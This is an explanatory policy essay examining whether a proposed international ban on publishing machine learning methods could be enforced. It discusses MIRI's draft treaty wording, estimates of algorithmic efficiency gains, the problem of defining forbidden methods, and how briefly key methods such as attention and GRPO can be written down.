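# Whether a ban on publishing machine learning methods could be enforced

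## What a publication ban would forbid and what counts as enforcing it

A publication ban on machine learning methods would make it illegal to share new techniques for building artificial intelligence (AI), whether in a research paper, computer code, an online post or a lecture. The idea comes from people who want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Their main proposals begin with hardware. Governments would find the specialised chips that large AI systems need and limit their use. A publication ban would add a limit on knowledge. Enforcing the two limits would involve very different problems, because advanced chips are expensive and come from a handful of factories, while a technique can fit in a short document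 or be memorised.

### Methods, weights, data and compute

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by adjusting a program to fit examples, instead of having a person write the rules. To build a program that guesses the next word of a text, for example, engineers start with a formula that contains billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. They give it a passage, compare its guess with the actual next word, calculate which small change to each number would have improved the guess, and make those changes. They repeat this over trillions of words. This process is called training, and running the finished program is called inference.

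The texts are the data, the arithmetic is the compute, and the numbers left at the end are the weights. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, or by the hardware that performs them. The method is the procedure: the shape of the formula (its architecture), the rule for changing the numbers (the optimizer), the measure of a good guess (the training objective), and any technique for running the finished system. The best-known example is the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that most current language models still use.

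The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, data and algorithmic advances as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. "Algorithm" is the usual word in this literature for a method. Some new methods let a system do things that no earlier system could do. Many only reduce the compute needed to reach the same capabilities, an effect that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks and describes in *AI software progress*. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little compute a given level of performance requires.

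Having a model's weights is different from knowing the method used to train it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, roughly what a laptop's drive holds. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but anyone who obtains the weights can run it on a few. Someone who obtains only the method still has to find the data and chips and train the model. A method is therefore less valuable to obtain than a finished model, but it stays useful for longer because it lowers the cost of every model later trained with it.

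### The draft treaty

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have also drafted the fullest version of a publication ban. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The treaty's hardware rules prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

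Article VIII covers "restricted research", broadly research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. An international body sorts this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. States must monitor controlled research and open it to review. They may not conduct prohibited research, and must stop everyone within their jurisdiction from conducting it. A separate paragraph forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and lists the ways of doing so: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration.

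That list covers much more than journals. Hosting could include a website that stores someone else's paper, and teaching could include a university course. Scher and his co-authors explain that the list is broad because a project can cross borders. A company in one country might hire an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and they want each state to be responsible for its own part. The paragraph binds governments directly and individuals only indirectly, through another article that requires each state to enact penalties for its own researchers.

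A related draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its sharing clause, in Article VIII, uses almost the same wording, with "banned" in place of "prohibited", though the two drafts describe the forbidden research differently. Neither text is close to becoming law. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest that domestic efforts could start with the publication and funding of research.

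### Why limits on hardware weaken

MIRI's researchers say they would rather not restrict research, but they propose doing so because a hardware limit becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues take as their baseline a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a dangerous system needs a training run on 10,000 H100s today, the same run would need about 3,300 after one year and about 1,100 after two. A rule that applies only to clusters of 5,000 chips or more would cover the run today but not a year later.

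The treaty's thresholds weaken in the same way. The number of chips needed after t years is 10,000 / g^t, where g is the yearly improvement factor, and it falls to 16 when t = ln(10,000/16) / ln g. With g = 3, that takes just under six years. The hundredfold gap between the two FLOP thresholds closes sooner. A result that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would then have to report the run. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but the limits would eventually cover home computers. Barnett thinks controlling compute will probably be infeasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

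Steady erosion of compute limits is easier to manage because governments could see it coming, but progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of progress at the average rate. They also worry that approaches to AI outside current machine learning might need far less compute from the start, and so fall below limits designed for large clusters.

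Estimates of how fast efficiency improves are uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. Their 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to roughly a twofold to sixfold improvement a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them, with halving times of about eight, six and seven and a half months.

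The newest comparison, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates to get a gain of 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that pool comes from falling prices for running a small set of open models, and Tadepalli warns that existing sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower figure, about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), looks for individual models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. It finds reductions from twofold to four-hundredfold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest figure, sixtyfold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress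 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends at many capability levels using weights that its author describes as subjective.

The table applies the same division to five of these rates, assuming that training runs last equally long, chips do not improve, and the gains hold at every scale.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | H100s needed after two years | Years until 16 H100s suffice |
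|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 3,900 | 13.7 |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 1,600 | 7.0 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 10× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 100 | 2.8 |
| 60× | MIRI | 3 | 1.6 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as progress. A small model can learn by imitating a large one's outputs (distillation), and engineers can improve a model considerably after its main training. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that estimates based on the main training run omit both, and thought that 3× per year was too low and 60× too high as a measure of how easily a latecomer can catch up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the measured improvement comes from better data. This matters more for a publication ban, because a law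 that suppressed every new method might then not affect the larger source of progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts the general point and argues that a durable halt would have to address compute, algorithms and data together.

Evidence also suggests that the gains depend heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. At 2023 levels of compute, the move from the LSTM, an earlier architecture for processing text, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale). At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain over a decade might be only twentyfold, less than the gain from hardware over the same period. But 10^16 FLOP is a millionth of the size of the run a person could do under the treaty without telling anyone,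 so the result is weak evidence that outlaws with little hardware would get little from new methods. Progress came mostly from a few large steps, which has a clearer consequence for enforcement, since most leaked methods would hardly matter but a rare one would matter enormously.

### Neighbouring policies

A research ban prohibits the work itself, published or not. The MIRI drafts contain both kinds of ban, in separate paragraphs. A scientist who devises a better optimizer and keeps it secret breaks only the research ban, while a blogger who explains somebody else's optimizer breaks only the publication ban. Publication leaves something for an inspector to find, but a research ban also has to reach people who work privately and give no outward sign of it.

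Companies already keep some of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Each company chooses how much to withhold, and the secrecy ends whenever the company sees an advantage in publishing or an employee takes the knowledge elsewhere. Scher includes this secrecy among the tools a treaty could build on. He thinks that if leading companies did not publish or leak their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which might be several months behind. He expects this to delay a secret project at first but to give no lasting assurance, partly because "algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure".

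Export controls on a model's weights protect a particular large file, which its owner can keep on a few well-defended machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sketches a policy in which the United States keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around weights. It could then regulate frontier AI at home without a treaty, at least for a while. Such a policy can succeed completely even if every method is public, because a rival state that knew how to build the model would still lack the chips to do so.

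### Three standards of success

People who argue over whether a ban "would work" often have different outcomes in mind. One is suppression, where a forbidden method never spreads beyond those who first had it. Another is delay, where the method spreads later than it otherwise would. A third is a slowdown of the whole field, where people find and spread fewer methods each year.

Suppose researchers now publish a hundred useful methods a year. After a ban takes effect, most researchers turn to other work, and the rest find ten new methods in the following year, all of which leak worldwide within three months. The ban has failed to suppress any of the ten and has delayed their spread by only three months, but it has cut the number of new methods by nine tenths.

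How much time a cut like that would gain depends on how progress responds to effort. Tadepalli uses a standard economic model in which the rate of progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is research output and λ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so losing some of them slows progress by less than their share. If λ is 1, a tenth of the research yields a tenth of the progress, and it would take almost 59 years before the 10,000-chip run from the earlier example needed only 16 chips. If λ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, progress falls only to 32% of its old rate, and the same reduction takes about 18 years. Scher guesses informally that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, so a tenth is at the cautious end of his range. The model leaves out that researchers who cannot read each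 other's results have less to build on, which would slow progress further.

However, progress can come in large jumps that an average rate doesn't show. If a ban slowed progress to a tenth of the threefold trend, a single leaked method that was as large an advance as the transformer would equal about 18 years of progress at the slowed rate. A ban could therefore keep almost all new methods from being published and still lose most of what it had gained through one leak. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take back a technique that others have learned.

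### The argument that a ban cannot work

The case against feasibility rests on five premises.

1. Methods are short. A few equations or a modest amount of code can hold everything that is new.
2. Channels are many. Text that short can travel by paper, code repository, private message or conversation, and no authority controls them all.
3. Practitioners are many. Trained people in many countries could put a new method to use.
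4. Written descriptions suffice. A practitioner can make the method work from the text, without its inventor's help.
5. Suppressed methods come back. If one group keeps a method secret, another group finds it independently.

The conclusion is that no publication ban could keep a useful method from spreading.

Together, the claims about length, channels, practitioners and descriptions imply that one disobedient person can do worldwide damage by leaking a method. If any of these claims is weakened, the harm from a leak is more limited. For instance, if a written description usually fails without hands-on help, a leaked paper would be much less useful than it looks. Rediscovery is a separate argument for the same conclusion and doesn't require a leak, so a defender of suppression has to answer both arguments. All five premises are matters of degree, and evidence can settle how far each one holds.

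Even if all the premises hold, the argument applies only to suppressing a method that somebody has already found. It doesn't cover how many people will be looking for the next one. The premise about rediscovery assumes a large and active field, where two groups find the same idea because both have the money and colleagues to work on the same problem. A research ban would take away much of that support.

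*Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues MIRI's side. It grants that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network to share results. But it argues that making the research illegal would still slow it a great deal, because most people and nearly all companies would obey (it suggests perhaps 99.9% of people, without evidence), police and intelligence agencies would pursue the rest, and the holdouts would lose most of their academic funding.

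This is a sound answer to the five premises because it claims only slowdown, not suppression. But the same text admits that nobody knows how many more breakthroughs separate current AI from systems able to build their successors, and that the number could be one. Slowdown would still have some value in that case. If breakthroughs arrive at random, cutting their rate to a tenth makes the average wait for the next one ten times longer, though it could still come in the first year. Barnett makes the more modest claim that governments would probably need some restriction on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

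Some people who want to slow AI down would not restrict the publication of methods. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with others, contains a "Plan A" in which cooperating governments regulate what companies may do with very large computing clusters and require AI research to be public. Under that plan, most improvement would come from added compute, which inspectors can measure, and companies would have less reason to race for new methods because they could not keep them secret. Governments could still agree to forbid a particular line of work after seeing it. The plan does not try to contain algorithms, which it treats as inherently hard to contain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that a radically better method, once found, would be immediately available to any secret project that wanted it.

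## Whether a rule can say which methods are forbidden

A publication ban depends on people deciding whether particular documents are allowed. A researcher has to decide whether she may post her results, an editor whether to accept a manuscript, and a website operator whether to delete an upload. A judge may eventually have to decide whether a defendant broke the ban. Each of them needs to tell a forbidden method from a permitted one, and all except the judge need to do it around the time the method appears, before anyone has built anything large with it. If they can't, police powers and penalties are of little use, because nobody knows whom to use them against.

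A rule could define forbidden methods by subject or by effect. A subject rule might forbid papers about new optimizers. Anyone trained in the field could apply it after reading the abstract, but it would catch many harmless papers and miss important ideas from other subjects. An effect rule forbids any method that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. It covers ideas that nobody has had yet, but the reader has to predict what a method will do. The drafts published so far rely mainly on effects.

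### Three wordings

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, architectures or techniques that leads either to better capabilities or to savings in computing resources, data, time or cost. The definition sets no minimum size, so a new way of phrasing questions to a chatbot would qualify if it produced better answers. Miotti lists new prompting techniques among the developments that will make dangerous systems cheaper to build. But his treaty does not prohibit algorithmic improvements. It caps training compute instead, with a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, regulation from 10^21 FLOP, and a yearly conference to revise the caps as methods improve.

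The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website prohibits improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most advanced ones, as defined in another article) if they would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. Even a 1% saving counts, so nobody has to argue about the size of an effect. The draft also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, a test that is easy to apply because it depends on the subject of the research. However, programmers have for decades used hand-written rules to build software that plans routes, proves theorems or schedules deliveries, and a literal reading would cover new work on all of it. The wording is clearer because it covers a great deal of ordinary engineering, but governments would have to police many more people as a result.

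Scher and colleagues narrowed the rule in November 2025. Their draft restricts improvements in training general-purpose systems that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computational resources needed. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics or climate modelling, if that work doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Most of computer science could continue unaffected, but the draft gives no number for "dramatically", so the reader has to decide what it means. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the phrase six months later without adding a number.

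The narrower text also fits poorly with the drafters' reasons. The drafters write in their commentary that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Five modest methods that each cut the necessary compute by a fifth would together cut it to about a third, if their effects multiplied. That equals a year of progress at the rate the drafters assume.

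In both MIRI drafts, the clause against sharing applies only to prohibited research, but neither article gives a test for distinguishing it from research that states merely monitor. An editor could therefore read the full text and still not know whether she may print a paper.

### Four hard cases

The table uses the most natural reading of each wording. "Covered" means only that the method falls within the definition, since a method that a MIRI draft covers may be placed in the monitored class.

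| Method | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that trains any neural network with a third less compute | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A matrix routine that takes less time for the same number of operations | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear |
| A finding about a model's internals that halves its training cost | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
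| The 2017 transformer paper, read when it appeared | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not covered |

An optimizer adjusts a model's numbers in the same way whether the model reads tumour scans or writes text, so its inventor may never have tried it on language. Its benefit is also hard to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the choice of optimizer made a difference of less than a factor of two. At the threefold yearly trend, a factor of two is about seven and a half months of progress, which one judge might call dramatic and another might not. The paper also cites later work in which SGD, an old and simple optimizer, performed almost as well as its popular successor Adam once researchers had found the right settings. A court would therefore have to assess both the new method's performance and how well the old one could have performed with better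 settings.

Whether a rule covers a faster matrix routine can depend on what the rule measures. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and so do many scientific simulations. FlashAttention computes one of the transformer's main steps with less movement of data in the chip's memory, which saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged. Miotti's definition mentions time and cost, so it covers such a routine. The November draft may not, because it refers to "computational resources", which could mean operations or hours on a chip, and the treaty's own thresholds count operations. A specialist who published a similar routine as a contribution to climate modelling could also point to the paragraph that encourages her work.

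Suppose that researchers studying a model's internals to learn why it deceives its users discover that half of its layers do almost nothing early in training, so engineers can skip them. The finding helps safety research and also makes the next model much cheaper. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against halting development, argues that work on making AI safe and work on making it capable are "almost inseparable". The rule would be hard to apply even if such overlaps were far rarer. The November draft's list of encouraged research doesn't mention safety, so the outcome would depend on whether halving the cost counts as dramatic. The draft requires each state to provide secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but those help only if the researchers realise what they have found.

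The transformer paper is the most instructive case because its results were striking from the start. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the savings from the transformer paper's own figures. The basic transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat an earlier system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. A larger version needed 2.3 × 10^19 to perform about as well as a group of models that had used 1.2 × 10^21, a factor of 52. Anyone who checked in 2017 could have seen a dramatic reduction in compute. But the paper presented the transformer mainly as a system for translation, a specific application, and whether it would also advance general capabilities depended on systems that did not yet exist.

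An examiner today would be more suspicious of a new architecture, whatever task its inventors tested it on. Regulators could turn that suspicion into a subject rule restricting all new architectures. The rule would probably cover another architecture as important as the transformer, but not an equally important advance in some other part of training.

### Importance that appears only at scale

An examiner who doubts her forecast could test the method. Small tests take little compute, but the evidence suggests they would miss some of the methods that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the move from the older LSTM architecture, together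 cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. So even an accurate measurement of one method doesn't show how much it will add to the others.

They then trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and modern transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted curves to the results. The transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the factor is 352, even for an early form of transformer.

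A second change also grew in value with scale. Developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used, and correcting the balance saved a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. An examiner looking for new algorithms might not have recognised this as a method, since it is only advice about proportions. Together the two changes account for 88% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale.

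The researchers extrapolated these figures from models far smaller than those companies sell. They accept that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and that the exact multiples depend on how steeply the LSTM's curve falls. The two changes still make up most of the gain when the difference in slope between the curves is 25% larger or smaller, so the finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is more reliable than the figure of 352.

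Sanderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained small language models at two sizes. The methods they had classed as dependent on large compute made the smaller models worse and only roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. A regulator relying on such a test would have allowed those methods. The opposite mistake, banning a method that doesn't help large models, is also likely. Scher cites industry engineers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail at scale.

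Larger tests would be more informative, but a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP already exceeds the draft treaty's threshold for approval and monitoring. A regulator running such tests would be doing research that the treaty forbids to everyone else, and might create the kind of more capable model that the regulator is meant to prevent. The draft already lets its technical body test new models securely in order to revise the compute thresholds. That body could presumably test methods under the same protections, though each trial would be expensive and there would be many methods to test.

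The same difficulty hampers people who want to break the rules. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as to use. If governments controlled the large clusters, an important method could go unrecognised in a public archive for years. That protection would last only as long as the hardware limit held, and a state with a hidden data centre could search the published papers for ideas to try.

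### A body that moves the line

Scher and colleagues leave cases like these to a Research Controls division, since they don't expect the treaty's text to settle them. Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would answer researchers' questions, interpret the categories, and change both the definition of restricted research and the boundary of the prohibited class. Their model is the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides from day to day what counts as secret nuclear weapons information, including information that private companies produce.

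Such a division could make the rule much less vague. It could rule that a twofold saving does not count as dramatic, or that routines like FlashAttention are always permitted, and after a few hundred rulings researchers would have something like case law. The drafters suggest a simpler test for medium-sized training runs, in which inspectors would check that the runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Inspectors would then need to know only whether a method was on the list, not what it might lead to. A whitelist for publication would forbid publishing any new machine learning method until the division had cleared it. Breaches of this rule would be easier to recognise than breaches of any other, but it would also be the broadest rule.

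Scher, discussing a duty to register research plans in advance, calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult". He argues that registration would at least make blame clearer, because any violation would come either from the authorities' mistake or from someone who had deliberately avoided the process. That helps with punishment but not with a method that the division has wrongly cleared. The division could forbid further work on the method and teaching of it the following year, but by then other people would have copies.

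The nuclear comparison is weakest on the question of which methods to forbid. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defines its secrets by subject, as data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. An official can usually tell whether a document concerns one of these subjects, but can't tell from the description of an optimizer whether it will matter at a scale nobody has tried. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear agency as a precedent for an agency that decides what to restrict, but they don't examine how often its decisions are right.

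If the division announced that a particular method was too dangerous to publish, it would also be telling every secret project which idea to pursue. It could inform only the person who had asked, but then other editors and website operators would have no ruling to apply. According to MIRI, the members of the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could veto the technical body's decisions. A government that wanted to keep a valuable method legal could therefore block a stricter definition.

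An imprecise rule matters less if the aim is only to slow progress, because most people working on cheaper training know that they are doing so. But to suppress methods, a regulator must also recognise the unusual paper whose importance isn't clear even to its author.

MIRI's researchers have publicly acknowledged that they have not settled which research should be forbidden. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published three months before the draft agreement, Scher (2025) accepted that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI is a particular difficulty in checking compliance. Which research to restrict is outside the stated scope of his 2026 paper on verification. Barnett hopes for restrictions aimed narrowly at research that increases general capabilities, but leaves their exact scope to later work.

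## How short the description of a method can be

After deciding which methods to forbid, a regulator would have to stop people from copying them, and the difficulty would depend partly on how long their descriptions are. The argument that a ban could not be enforced depends on the assumption that an important method fits in a few equations. Writing out two well-known methods in full tests this assumption directly.

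### Two methods written out

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer's central step lets the model use information from other tokens when it processes a given one. In "the river burst its banks", for instance, "river" shows which kind of bank the writer means. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, call this step scaled dot-product attention and define it in one line:

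```
Attention(Q,K,V) = softmax(QK^T/sqrt(d_k))V
```

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information that would help at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token contains, and the value carries the information itself. Q, K and V are tables that stack these lists for all the tokens. The T means that the rows of K become columns, so that the multiplication pairs every query with every key. For each pair, the model multiplies matching entries and adds up the results (a dot product), which gives a high score when the query and key fit together. The model then divides each score by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. In the original model d_k is 64, so it divides by 8. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V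 produces a weighted average of the values.

The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product of 64 pairs has variance 64, so a typical score is about 8. Scores that large would make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, and training would then barely change the model's numbers. "Attention Is All You Need" notes that dot-product attention already existed without the scaling factor, so the new part of the formula is ten characters long. The paper's larger contribution, which also takes only a sentence to explain, was to build a whole model around attention and drop the older step-by-step processing of text.

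Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a more recent method, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual technique, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how good an answer should be, and judges each answer against that estimate. GRPO removes the second model. It generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. In simplified notation:

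```
A = (r-mean(r))/std(r)
p = new/old
k = ref/new
J = mean(min(p*A,clip(p,1-e,1+e)*A)-b*(k-log(k)-1))
```

Here r is an answer's score and A is its advantage over the rest of the group. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The terms new, old and ref are the probabilities of a token under the model being trained, the version that wrote the answers, and an earlier version kept for reference. Training adjusts the model to increase J, which averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. The product p*A rewards the model for making tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. The clip removes the reward for moving a probability by more than a small fraction e in one round.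 The final term, weighted by b, penalises the model for drifting from the reference version. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with software tools, omits that term, so its formula is even shorter.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says GRPO saves memory because it needs two copies of the model where PPO needs three. In the DeepSeek experiment, GRPO training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The lower figure is for the same model before reinforcement learning, so the gain doesn't measure how much GRPO improves on PPO.

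### Why the equations can be so short

Without spaces, the attention formula has 41 characters and the four lines of GRPO have 87, so both would fit in one text message. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up a terabyte, about 24 billion times as much as the attention formula. Uploading them over a 100-megabit connection would take 22 hours. If a company limited its outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the upload would take three months, long enough for the company to notice the theft. The limit would not protect the four lines of GRPO, because an employee could memorise them.

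However, these formulas are short because readers already know a great deal. Anyone who uses them needs to know what softmax does and how to train a network, and can get working code for both from free software libraries. The formulas describe what a new method adds to this public knowledge. A publication ban could not make that knowledge secret again, so the first methods found under a ban would also have short descriptions. A method that built on five earlier secret methods would take longer to describe, because an outsider would need all six explained. If a ban held for many years, a single leak would therefore become somewhat less useful on its own.

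### A complete language model in 200 lines

A fairer measure of length would also include the background. *microgpt*, published in February 2026 by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, comes close to including all of it. It is a single file of 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model in plain Python, without any machine learning library. The file contains code to load the data and split it into tokens, calculate how each number in the model should change, run a transformer, update the numbers with the Adam optimizer, and generate new text.

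The model has 4,192 parameters and learns from about 32,000 first names. After a minute of training on a laptop, it produces invented names such as "karai" and "vialan". Karpathy says the file contains the full algorithmic content and that "everything else is just efficiency."

Other programmers have made the code even smaller. HN Showcase, a site that collects programming projects, describes PicoGPT, which fits a version of the same training program into 39 lines of JavaScript. Once compressed, it is small enough for the largest standard QR code, which holds just under 3,000 bytes. *chat gpt 2 in c* describes a program of about the same size that runs OpenAI's much larger GPT-2, using only about 600 bytes for the transformer. But this program can't train a model, so it has to load GPT-2's finished weights from a separate file, which contains 1.6 billion numbers for the largest version.

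Karpathy lists many things his 200-line program leaves out. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens of text instead of a list of names, and they filter the text for quality, remove duplicates and mix sources in chosen proportions. They split the text into tokens from a vocabulary of around 100,000 instead of into single letters. Training runs on thousands of chips for months, and a poorly chosen setting can waste millions of dollars. Further training then turns the model into an assistant, and separate software serves it to millions of users. Karpathy argues, perhaps rightly, that none of this changes the core algorithm, but the draft treaties would restrict methods that only improve efficiency. The length of his program is therefore a poor guide to the length of everything a ban would cover.

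### Longer methods

Willison (2025) describes nanochat, a more practical program also by Karpathy. It has about 8,000 lines and covers training, inference and a web page for chatting with the model. In four hours on eight H100s, for about $100, it can train a model that holds an almost coherent conversation. Eight H100s are half of what the MIRI treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Unlike microgpt, nanochat relies on PyTorch, a large public library, so it runs more code than its own 8,000 lines.

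The training pipelines of large companies have the longest descriptions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, gives the example of a custom pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Some of that length comes from low-level code for particular chips. For example, the attention formula is one line of mathematics, and a slow program can implement it almost directly, but a fast program such as FlashAttention also needs detailed instructions for the chip.

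Data preparation adds length in a different way, because the central finding may be short while using it can take enormous work. The DeepSeek researchers tested whether learning computer code first helps a model with mathematics. They trained a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and it solved 21.9% of a set of school-level problems. A model trained on general text in the first stage solved 19.1%. The method can be described in five words, "train on code before mathematics", but a reader who wanted to apply it would have to assemble both collections and pay for the training.

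The table compares these sizes at one byte per character and an assumed 40 characters per line of code, with 50,000 lines as an example of a large pipeline.

| Text | Approximate size | Copies that would fit in a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Attention formula | 41 bytes | 24 billion |
| GRPO, four lines | 87 bytes | 11 billion |
| PicoGPT, compressed | under 3,000 bytes | over 330 million |
| microgpt | 8,000 bytes | 125 million |
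| nanochat | 320,000 bytes | 3 million |
| Large training pipeline | 2 million bytes | 500,000 |
| Weights with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 1 |

A long method is safer than a short one mainly because there are fewer ways to leak all of it. The pipeline is too long for an engineer to memorise or explain in one conversation, and a thief is more likely to miss some part of it. But even the pipeline is small enough to email, so its length gives almost no protection against someone who can copy files.

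### Whether valuable methods are harder to steal

A ban would be easier to enforce if the most important methods also took the longest to describe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example of a valuable method that is hard to defend is the transformer's attention mechanism, which could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They reached this judgement after consulting twenty experts and reviewing the literature, and did not calculate a correlation from a sample of methods.

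Enforcement may be even harder because the two changes that dominated Gundlach's experiments, the transformer and a better ratio of training text to model size, can both be described briefly. But outsiders can study only the methods that became public, and companies may have kept valuable methods with long descriptions secret.

RAND's researchers look at more than length. They use four characteristics to assess how well an organisation can protect an insight, and two more to assess how much an adversary would want it:

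- **Size** is how much information the insight contains and how intricate it is.
- **Access** is how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small team can keep a trade secret, but a technique that every engineer applies has many possible leakers.
- **Medium** is where the insight exists, such as in source code, a design document or somebody's memory. One training recipe may exist in all of these, so protecting the code still leaves the developers who can explain it.
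- **Observability** is how much outsiders can infer from a finished system. A small training trick may leave no trace, whereas competitors could easily notice the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
- **Transferability** is how easily the insight carries over to other models, tasks and hardware. Code written for one type of chip would score low, while attention has spread from translation to most language models.
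- **Shelf life** is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage, before somebody improves on it or finds it independently.

RAND wrote this framework for companies guarding their own secrets. A company can limit access by telling fewer employees, but a government enforcing a publication ban would have to deal with everyone who had already read a paper. Observability also creates a gap in the law, because a company could obey a rule against sharing and still reveal the outline of a method by selling a product that uses it. The length of the full description would then hardly matter, since competitors would need only the idea that the method works.

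### Short texts that people tried to suppress

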